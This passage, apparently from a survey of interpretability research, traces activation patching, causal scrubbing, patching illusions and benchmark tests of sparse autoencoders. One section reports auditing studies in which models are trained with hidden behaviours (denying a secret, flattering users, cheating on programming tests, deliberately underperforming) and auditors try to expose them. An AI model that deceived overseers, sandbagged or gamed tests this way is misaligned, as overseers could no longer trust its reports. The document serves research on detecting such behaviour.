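Six months later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) published the paper that made the technique famous, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They called the technique causal tracing and used it to study where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject of each prompt, such as "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last word of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. MLPs seemed to matter most at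 that position, where restoring their outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues then developed an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model places the Space Needle in, say, Paris. Nanda's 2022 guide mistakenly credited activation patching to this paper, although its method section cites Vig and colleagues as the source of the causal analysis. Belinkov co-wrote both papers.

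The correction came quickly, in September 2023, when Zhang and Nanda credited Vig and colleagues in the first lines of their abstract. Two months later, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) credited both 2020 papers and listed "interchange intervention", "resample ablation" and "causal tracing" as other names for the same operation. The variety of names probably made the history harder to follow. Mueller and colleagues organised their 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability around causal mediation analysis, the framework that Vig and colleagues had brought to NLP.

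### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

"Resample ablation" comes from causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. Researchers use it to test a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and what information they carry. They replace each part's activation with one from a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, or from any random input if the part is supposed to be irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

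Causal abstraction, which grew out of Geiger's work, also swaps activations between inputs to test a hypothesis. But it typically tests for a specific change in the output, while causal scrubbing tests whether performance is preserved. Suppose someone claims that the toy model reads b. Both tests reject this claim. In an interchange intervention, the researcher gives b the value from a sentence with the opposite number and predicts that the verb will change, but it never does. In causal scrubbing, the researcher keeps the number encoded in b and takes a from a random sentence, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

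Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction differ more when a hypothesis is vague. If someone claims only that the output depends on a and b in some way, causal scrubbing leaves both values intact, so the hypothesis passes even though it is almost uninformative. Causal abstraction needs an explicit algorithm before it can predict anything. But causal scrubbing replaces all the supposedly irrelevant parts at once, so it is good at exposing anything important the researcher left out.

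Geiger and colleagues published interchange interventions more than two years before causal scrubbing appeared. The similarity between the two methods alone does not show how much one influenced the other, since anyone who wants to test a claim about an activation may think of replacing it with an equivalent one. Later versions of the theory of causal abstraction include causal scrubbing among the methods the theory can describe.

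### How the choice of patch affects the answer

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding noise to the key words, as Meng and colleagues did, and replacing them with similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLPs in groups of five neighbouring layers gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a hardly visible one with replaced words. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

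The two methods also found different attention heads in the GPT-2 circuit for choosing names. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, replacement found one of the three main heads that output the name and neither of the two that detect repeated names. Noise found one of the heads that detect repeated names but none that output the name. With noise, another head that normally helps with the task appeared to harm it. Noise probably disrupts this head because it is in the first layer and reads the noisy vectors directly.

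The choice of score also affects which heads are found. With replaced names, measuring probability identified only one of the two main heads that work against the right answer, while measuring the difference between the two names' log probabilities identified both. If a corrupted prompt leaves the right name with a probability of 1%, a harmful head can lower that probability by at most one percentage point, but the logarithm can fall without limit.

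Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting inputs by replacing words rather than adding noise, and measuring the effect with the logit difference. They do not claim that every result based on noise is wrong. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. Attribution researchers already knew a version of this problem, because their results depend on the choice of reference input.

### Parts that cover for each other

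A modified version of the toy model outputs max(a, b), the larger of the two numbers. It chooses "are" when the output is 1 and "is" when the output is 0.

| Intervention | Output, plural subject | Output, singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set a to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch a from a sentence with the opposite number | 1 | 1 |
| Patch b from a sentence with the opposite number | 1 | 1 |

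Ablating either part alone has no effect, so neither seems to matter. Patching in the plural value reveals them, but only when the subject is singular. Causal scrubbing would also refute the claim that the model reads only a. Replacing b with its value from random sentences leaves the output correct for all plural subjects but only half of the singular ones, so accuracy falls to 75%.

Attribution research has an almost exact precedent. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced the DeepLIFT method, used a small network in which either of two inputs was enough to produce the full output. Removing one input did not change the output, and the gradient was also zero.

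Both parts of max(a, b) are always active, but the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 do much of their work only after the main heads are removed. A researcher who watches the intact model may therefore not notice them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) showed that later components also compensate for ablated ones in large language models. An ablation thus measures how well the damaged model performs after any such compensation, which can be quite different from what the component does in the intact model. Researchers trained on circuits seem to have been the first to describe this compensation inside language models in detail.

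### Effects that the patch creates

An intervention can also make an unused part of a model look important. Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation, because a model may represent a property along a direction that matches no single neuron. They can search automatically for a direction that changes the output in the desired way. Makelov and colleagues showed that this search can select a direction that affects the output when patched, even though the model doesn't normally use it.

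Suppose a component has two numbers, b and d. b is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing later in the model uses it. d is always 0, but if it were 1, the model would output "are". Makelov and colleagues call b disconnected and d dormant. In normal use, this component does not help make the verb agree with its subject. Replacing both numbers for a singular subject, (−1, 0), with those for a plural subject, (1, 0), changes nothing, because d is still 0.

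Now patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The formula for patching the plural value into the singular sentence is

patched = singular + (v·plural − v·singular) v

The two projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, and their difference, √2, times v is (1, 1). The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). Since d is now 1, the model chooses "are". The direction correlates with number because of b and affects the output because of d, but the model never combines the two on its own.

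Real MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP turns 3,072 neuron activations into an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on that output. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction on the name task. It seemed to encode the position of a name, although it lay in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and that one passed further tests, so they do not reject the method as a whole.

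Meng and colleagues treated successful fact edits as support for their account of where facts are stored. But Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that similar edits also work in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can succeed by activating a dormant direction, whether or not the layer stored the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact was originally stored. The same doubt applies in principle to Giulianelli and colleagues' 2018 experiment, since a step along a probe's direction might also activate something normally dormant.

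In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute the argument. They object that explanations most people would accept can also count as illusions under the proposed definition, and they attribute the examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The algebra is sound, but researchers still dispute how often such directions mislead them in practice. A simple precaution is to patch the whole component as well. If this has no effect but patching one direction inside it does, either the component contains two effects that normally cancel out or the patch has created a new effect.

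This problem has no close equivalent in attribution, where researchers score words already in the input instead of searching for a direction. Mechanistic interpretability researchers identified it while working on a method developed by Geiger and colleagues.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

In the model with max(a, b), a circuit that contains only a gives the right answer for every sentence, and so does one that contains only b. With ten such parts instead of two, any non-empty selection works, so there are 1,023 perfectly accurate circuits. Preferring the smallest circuits cuts the number to ten, but gives no reason to choose among them.

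Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that they found many incompatible explanations for the same network, and explanations for random networks too. A network may contain several circuits that reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit may fit more than one account of what its parts compute. Larger networks have more structure that could rule out some candidates, but they also have far more candidates, too many to check them all.

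Causal abstraction has the same problem. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, and usually allows only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment with randomly weighted language models that could not do the name task, interchange interventions using flexible maps still agreed with the proposed algorithm 100% of the time.

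NLP researchers had seen this problem with probes. A random network keeps different sentences distinguishable, so a flexible map can identify the sentence and compute the rest itself, much as Hewitt and Liang's larger probes memorised labels. Restricting the map to linear functions helps, as it does with probes, because a linear map can compute less on its own. But the restriction is only justified if models represent the relevant variables linearly, which the test cannot establish.

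Attribution research offers precedents for the wider problem. Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave the same prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2019 study by Dombrowski and colleagues, who altered images to change the saliency map arbitrarily while keeping the classifier's output the same. In 2019, researchers could still hope that looking inside the model would show which explanation was right.

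*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes that call for different remedies. Sometimes the data are too limited to decide between explanations, as with a probe that could rely on any of several correlated properties. Restricting the explanations a method may propose can help. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient alone, and researchers need more informative interventions. For max(a, b), setting a and b to different values is enough. The output is 1 whichever of them is 1, which rules out both the claim that the model reads only a and the claim that it reads only b.

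## Comparisons with simple baselines and on practical tasks

An explanation can be faithful and still be of little use. For example, a faithful saliency map would show an engineer that the film-review classifier had learned to rely on scores such as "2/10", but reading thirty misclassified reviews might show it sooner. To find out whether an interpretation is useful, researchers have to compare it with a simpler method on a task with a measurable result. Attribution methods have mostly done badly on such tests, and in 2025 several groups reported that SAEs did too.

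### Finding planted bugs

Several practical tests of attribution used human participants. In a 2020 ACL paper, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal examined which explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. The same year, Julius Adebayo, who had led the 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps, and colleagues tested whether attribution helps people identify simple bugs. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues review these and other evaluations and conclude that attribution methods often struggle to beat trivial baselines. In a 2021 study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues, attribution was less useful on one task than looking at examples from the data.

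Casper and colleagues wanted a debugging test with a known right answer, so they planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A trojan is a deliberate bug that makes a network misclassify its input in a particular way when a particular trigger appears. They planted the trojans by altering a small share of the training images or their labels. Four triggers were patches. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network label the picture "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label the photograph "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

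They tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained one of the patches, and measured how closely each method's map matched the patch's location. The baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, not including integrated gradients, did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

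The scoring may be harsh, because a map that highlighted only the emoji's eyes and mouth would lose marks for leaving out the rest of the patch, even if the network recognised the emoji by those features alone. But the test also gave attribution a large advantage by supplying pictures that trigger the bug. An engineer who already has such pictures has done most of the work of finding it.

Feature synthesis does not need such pictures, because it generates images that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the trigger will appear in them. Casper and colleagues showed images from nine synthesis methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people chose correctly less than half the time, and no method worked when the trigger was a visual style.

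One of the methods was feature visualisation, which Chris Olah had helped to develop. One way of generating the images was among the best methods, but another showed no convincing success. Images for internal neurons were less helpful than images for the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that it is hard to learn about a model's overall behaviour by studying a few internal neurons, a concern that also applies to circuit research.

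The researchers conclude that synthesis achieves more than attribution with less information. The comparison is loose because the attribution maps were scored automatically, while people judged the synthesised images. The researchers also caution that trojans are probably easier to find than real bugs, because planting them creates unusually strong associations, and that a tool that fails on these 12 trojans may still be valuable.

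### Detecting and steering concepts

Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead tests methods on two practical tasks. In concept detection, a method must distinguish passages that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from passages that do not. In steering, it must make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

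The models were Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained by Google DeepMind. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each model layer they studied from the automatic labels of the SAEs' own latents. A language model wrote 72 example passages for each concept, which the supervised methods could learn from along with 72 passages without it. The simplest of these methods, difference-in-means, uses the direction

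w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Projecting an activation onto w gives a detection score, and adding a multiple of w to the activations steers the model. A bag of words is an even simpler baseline for detection, because it counts the words in a passage and doesn't use the model at all.

For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

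score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A model that can only talk about the bridge therefore scores badly. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
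| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.246 | – |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept and uses it both to detect the concept and to steer the model. They conclude that steering through activations still performs far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, although ReFT-r1 narrows the gap.

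The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. NLP researchers had met the same problem when they tried to infer what information a model uses from what a probe can extract. Choosing the SAE latent with labelled data raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not help with steering. The SAE therefore often had a latent that detected the concept well, but it was not the one whose label named the concept. The 0.917 is less impressive because counting words scored 0.914, even though the test included passages that used related words in a different sense.

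The attribution methods did worst. Gradient times input had an AUROC of 0.246, where 0.5 is chance, so it usually ranked the passages the wrong way round. Reversing its sign would have given 0.754, better than the SAE latents chosen by label. The low score therefore reflects how the researchers turned word scores into a judgement of a passage more than how much information the gradients contained.

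Wu and colleagues blame the SAEs' results partly on the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation on Gemma 2 9B. They instead matched latents to the tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering with SAEs came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several of the site's forums, though prompting still scored higher.

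The labels were thus a large part of the problem. But the comparison with LoRA is uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 or so best matches between a latent and a tag on each forum, whereas the original test sampled its concepts from the whole list. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept cannot replace it with one that the SAE represents well. The LoRA score also came from the original concepts, and LoRA might have done better with the new, simpler labels, as prompting did.

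### Sparse autoencoders as probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better when trained on SAE latents than on raw activations. In theory, latents should help when data are poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to fit noise. The researchers collected 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B.

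Their test simulates someone choosing among several tools to solve a problem. This person trains five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, picks the best one on validation data, and measures it on fresh test data. They then repeat the process with SAE probes added to the options, which should raise the test score if SAE probes are useful. Picking the winner by its test score would be misleading, because with enough SAEs to choose from, one would score highest by luck.

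With plenty of data, an SAE probe was the best option on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They did not help on average with as few as two training examples, with one class as rare as 5%, or with up to half of the labels flipped at random. They also generalised worse to altered text in most cases. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, and the latent was not active on the French phrase.

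Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Their SAE probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets and found that it raised the share on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary ones from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in this comparison used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team gave these probes access to the whole text too, through a small learned attention layer, the SAE probes' share dropped to 8.7%.

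The result was similar when they used SAEs to find faults in datasets. Using a latent for punctuation, they found that, in a collection of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They found the same pattern with an ordinary probe by looking at which words activated it most. In a LessWrong post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team describe being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times before a stronger baseline removed the advantage.

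A more favourable result came from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a single latent for ungrammatical text classified apparently mislabelled sentences much better than an ordinary probe did. A single latent has little capacity to learn the dataset's mistakes. But on the full set of sentences, with the labels corrected, the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that were labelled correctly from the start.

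Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, published their own negative results in 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). The data also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used jailbreaks and datasets absent from the training data.

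An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on this test, with an AUROC above 0.999. Probes that used about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAE was losing some relevant information.

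This and the parallel studies led Smith and colleagues to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not call them useless. For example, SAEs had helped the team notice that all the questions in their training data were harmless, so a probe could have succeeded by looking for question marks. They fixed this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAEs in a way the final scores don't measure.

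### What a failed task shows

Smith and colleagues say they found their results hard to interpret. The SAEs may not have learned the right concepts. Or "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give poor sparse probes. A third possibility is that the SAEs represent misleading patterns, such as question marks, as clearly as the real signal, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from relying on those patterns. Better training could fix the first problem but not the second.

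Their task also left little room for success, because a new method can at best match a baseline that scores above 0.999. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for harder conditions, but they too point out that the model's true features, if known, might make only slightly better probes than raw activations.

The three negative studies all relied mainly on Gemma Scope, so they are not fully independent, and flaws in that collection could explain some of their shared result. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests with different SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing.

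Researchers can still learn about a model from a method that loses to a baseline. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov's claim that Pythia-70M marks only the plural depends on their interventions, so it would stand even if a linear probe detected plurals better than an SAE. Similarly, the failure of the "living room" latent suggests that the latent represents an English phrase and not the idea of a living room. Practical tests matter more for claims that SAEs will help people monitor or control AI systems, because these are claims about usefulness.

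Success needs care too, since the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues did nearly as well as trained ones on sparse probing.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

The best practical reason to look inside a model may be to find something hidden there. A linear probe needs labelled examples, which an auditor cannot supply without knowing what to look for. SAEs need no labels, so an auditor might use them to find possibilities nobody had thought of.

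In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model always answered as if the user were a woman but said it didn't know the user's gender. A second language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various tools. The logit lens and SAEs consistently improved its guesses, but the most effective technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling is a black-box technique, meaning it requires no access to the model's activations.

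In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or cheating on programming tests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

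The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using only ordinary chat. Three black-box techniques, including prefilling, made almost no difference when the agent ran them itself. When another language model wrote many varied prompts for these techniques, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Much of the gain therefore came from automating the prompt writing.

The effect of tools that use the model's activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% across all models, partly because steered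 models often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

SAEs did help in one case. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using an SAE. It used the SAE's latents for AI governance and criticism of government to work out what to ask about. But prefilling with automatically written prompts found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts, as did a black-box technique in which the model continues plain text outside the chat format. Without these comparisons, the improvement over chat alone would look like strong evidence for SAEs.

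The agent also failed to use some good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE output included latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same latents, so the low success rate partly reflects the agent's ability. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the SAEs' raw output heavily before the agent could use it, and other filters might have worked better or worse.

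Tests with artificial secrets may overstate how well tools that read activations work, because training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces in its activations that are unusually easy to read. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce this effect in two of their three kinds of model by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data. Nobody knows whether a behaviour that emerged during ordinary training would leave traces that are as easy to read.

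Black-box methods have limits too. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models in a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and others. Interpretability might help in such cases, but this result does not show that it would.

Measuring what interpretability adds is even harder when a company examines a new model before release. Benchmark researchers know what they planted, so they can count successes with and without a tool, but nobody has a full list of the problems in a real audit. An auditor who finds a problem with an SAE must still check whether ordinary prompting would have revealed it. Outsiders can rarely try both methods, since external auditors generally had only black-box access to unreleased models when Cywiński and colleagues wrote in 2025.

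### Who asked for baselines

The idea that interpretability methods should be tested on useful tasks is older than mechanistic interpretability. Casper and colleagues trace it to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim and a 2020 article in a philosophy journal. In NLP, critics complained that interpretability research seldom helped people build better models. Hase and Bansal were testing explanations on people by 2020.

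In 2021 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed on the Alignment Forum that researchers test their tools by auditing models, and Casper and colleagues cite this proposal as a precedent for their trojans. Their funders included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, so their critique of attribution came from within the safety movement.

Both communities contributed to the SAE comparisons of 2025. Most of the researchers behind AxBench were at Stanford, among them the NLP professors Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Manning. They had a grant from Open Philanthropy and thanked Neel Nanda for advice on choosing SAE latents. Kantamneni and colleagues, who presented their paper at ICML that year, did the work in the MATS programme with Nanda as senior author. They wrote on LessWrong that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Nanda also belonged to the DeepMind team that had released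 Gemma Scope and then reported its failures. Some of the toughest tests of SAEs were thus carried out by the people with the most invested in them.

Opinions of SAEs did not split by community either. While Nanda's team was moving to other research, Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's organisers, published a paper with Dana Arad and Aaron Mueller arguing that SAEs are good for steering "if you select the right features". Jørgensen and Hansen later used a measure from that paper to choose their latents. In 2026, Barez and colleagues cited several recent calls, including one by Stella Biderman and others, for interpretability research to be more useful in practice and to make claims that others can reproduce and refute.

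## Researchers' accounts of reinvention and research taste

Researchers use "research taste" to mean judgement about which problems and methods deserve effort. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 podcast interview, Olah divides research skill into taste, the ability to pick good problems and good ways to approach them, and technique, which covers practical skills such as training models and writing code. Neel Nanda uses the term more broadly in *My Research Process* (2025), applying it to every decision without an obvious right answer, including which odd results to follow up and which experiments will settle a question.

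Olah and Nanda both say that taste is hard to learn because feedback comes slowly. A bug shows up within minutes, but it can take months to find out whether a project was worth starting. Both therefore advise newcomers to use a mentor's judgement. Olah suggests listing some problems and asking the mentor to rate each from one to ten. Nanda suggests predicting the mentor's answers before hearing them, and compares those answers to labelled training data.

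Students presumably pick up their mentor's blind spots too, so a student whose mentor never mentions probing papers will learn not to look for them. Nanda also warns that taste "often translates poorly from other fields". He may be right, but a community that undervalued experience from neighbouring fields would believe the same thing. Neither he nor Olah offers evidence beyond his own career.

### Casper's charge

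In 2023 Stephen Casper accused the AI safety interpretability community of having "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. He was a member of that community and discussed his criticisms with Olah and Nanda. He described a small group, connected by personal relationships and the Alignment Forum, in which some people spoke a little dismissively of "traditional interpretability".

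Some of his comparisons were broad. He argued that working out a network's algorithm is much like program synthesis (automatically writing programs to fit a specification), which computer scientists already knew was very hard. He also considered detecting a deceptive model almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan. His claims about superposition and contrast-consistent search were narrower, which makes them easier to check.

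Casper also reported that he had often heard people tell junior researchers to dive into projects rather than read much of the literature. He did not say who gave this advice or how often, so it is unclear how common it was. Nanda gives milder advice in a later essay. He recommends learning mainly by doing research, but also tells newcomers to read papers actively, for example by guessing the results before looking at them. Starting projects before reading much does little harm if the mentor knows the literature and can say when someone has already tried an idea. Otherwise, the student may spend months on a problem that another field has solved.

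### Superposition and disentanglement

Machine learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012, when Yoshua Bengio and others used the term for networks that mix several properties of the data in the same neurons. Olah and his co-authors instead wrote about "polysemantic" neurons and "superposition". Casper thought two groups were now studying the same problem under different names.

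A small example shows how far the ideas overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents plural with the direction (1, 1) and past tense with (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic, and a disentanglement researcher would call the representation entangled. But the two directions are at right angles, so a change of coordinates separates them perfectly.

Superposition is a stronger claim. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines it as representing more features than there are dimensions. If a layer with two dimensions has to represent three features, it can space their directions 120 degrees apart. Measuring one feature then also picks up −0.5 times the strength of any other active feature, because cos 120° = −0.5. No change of coordinates can make three directions in a plane independent.

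This does little harm if features are rare. In Nanda's example, two features share one direction but point opposite ways. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, the arrangement is useful on about 2% of inputs, and the features collide on only 0.01% (1% of 1%).

Polysemanticity therefore means nearly the same thing as entanglement, but superposition adds a claim about how many features there are and how rarely they occur. A rotation is a sufficient remedy for the first two features, but superposition requires a dictionary with more directions than the layer has neurons, which is why researchers built sparse autoencoders. Casper noted that most papers on entanglement study autoencoders but did not think this made much difference. The example suggests that the number of features does make a difference.

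His better precedent is a 2016 paper from language research by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues. They described the vector of an ambiguous word, such as "tie", as a superposition of vectors for its separate meanings, and recovered those vectors with sparse coding, which represents each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The paper therefore anticipated both the term "superposition" and much of the idea behind SAEs. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that NLP researchers had long been interested in sparse representations, and cite several papers from 2018 and 2019.

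Casper's complaint about citation is fair in the case of *Zoom In*, which mentioned the disentanglement literature without citing any of it. But Anthropic researchers had partly corrected the omission by the time he complained. He accepted that the *Zoom In* authors knew the literature, and that Anthropic researchers discussed earlier work much more thoroughly when they returned to superposition in 2022.

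### Contrast-consistent search and probing

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022 to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as true, without using labels. They write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and collect the model's hidden state for each version. A linear classifier turns these states into two probabilities of being true, p₁ and p₂. Training minimises

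(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The squared sum is smallest when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for two contradictory answers. The other term stops the classifier from answering 0.5 to everything. Its penalty is 0.25 for two answers of 0.5, but only 0.01 for answers of 0.9 and 0.1.

This classifier is a probe, and Burns and colleagues call it one. Casper objected that they did not engage with the probing literature, which included at least one earlier paper on unsupervised probes, and that their name for the method hid the connection. He preferred the name "contrastive probing". He called these objections nitpicks and named no earlier probe with this training objective, so the method may still be a real contribution.

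The neglected literature was still relevant, because NLP researchers had learned to ask what else a probe might be detecting. The objective here rewards consistency, so a probe can satisfy it by detecting any property that, like truth, holds for exactly one of the two versions. If each prompt mentions which answer a character called Alice believes, a probe that detects agreement with Alice gives one version a probability of 1 and the other 0, so its loss is zero even if Alice is always wrong.

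Casper's charge is partly right in both cases. The safety researchers gave too little attention to relevant earlier work, but they also added something that the older terms do not cover.

### Complaints from NLP researchers

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected social media posts from 2023 and 2024 in which several NLP researchers made similar complaints. Yonatan Belinkov welcomed one paper as important but said it did not engage with about five years of research on its topics, including direct precedents and better baselines. Michael Saxon complained about people who study large language models without engaging with the ACL literature. Jacob Andreas was "excited" that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". In 2024, Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic interpretability community rediscover manifolds (curved shapes in a model's activation space),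 and recommended earlier work that would let its members "skip some steps".

These posts are evidence of annoyance, but they do not show how much work was duplicated. Saphra and Wiegreffe chose posts that illustrated a divide they already believed in, and reprinted them with the writers' permission. They did not collect posts from NLP researchers who saw no problem. It is also unclear whether all the posts were about mechanistic interpretability. Belinkov criticised a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, who work on AI safety but presented their method as an alternative to studying neurons and circuits. Yoav Artzi's "likely not new" remark was about language models' ability to work with word meanings, and he conceded that current models are probably much better at it.

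The critics also had a stake in these complaints. Belinkov had spent years on the research he wanted people to cite, and Casper had co-written the survey he recommended to readers. They could still be right, since the people who had an idea first are often the best able to recognise when it is repeated. But they are quicker to notice when others overlook their work than when they overlook someone else's.

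NLP researchers also overlooked things. They paid little attention to the forums where the newcomers posted, and ACL's former rules on preprints gave outsiders a reason to publish elsewhere. They also had to relearn lessons from their own field. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that critics of word vectors had pointed out by 2016 that some interesting properties of the vectors were unrelated to how well models performed. Researchers then had to learn nearly the same thing about probes. When Andreas wrote that "we" reinvent probing, he may have been speaking ironically or including his own colleagues.

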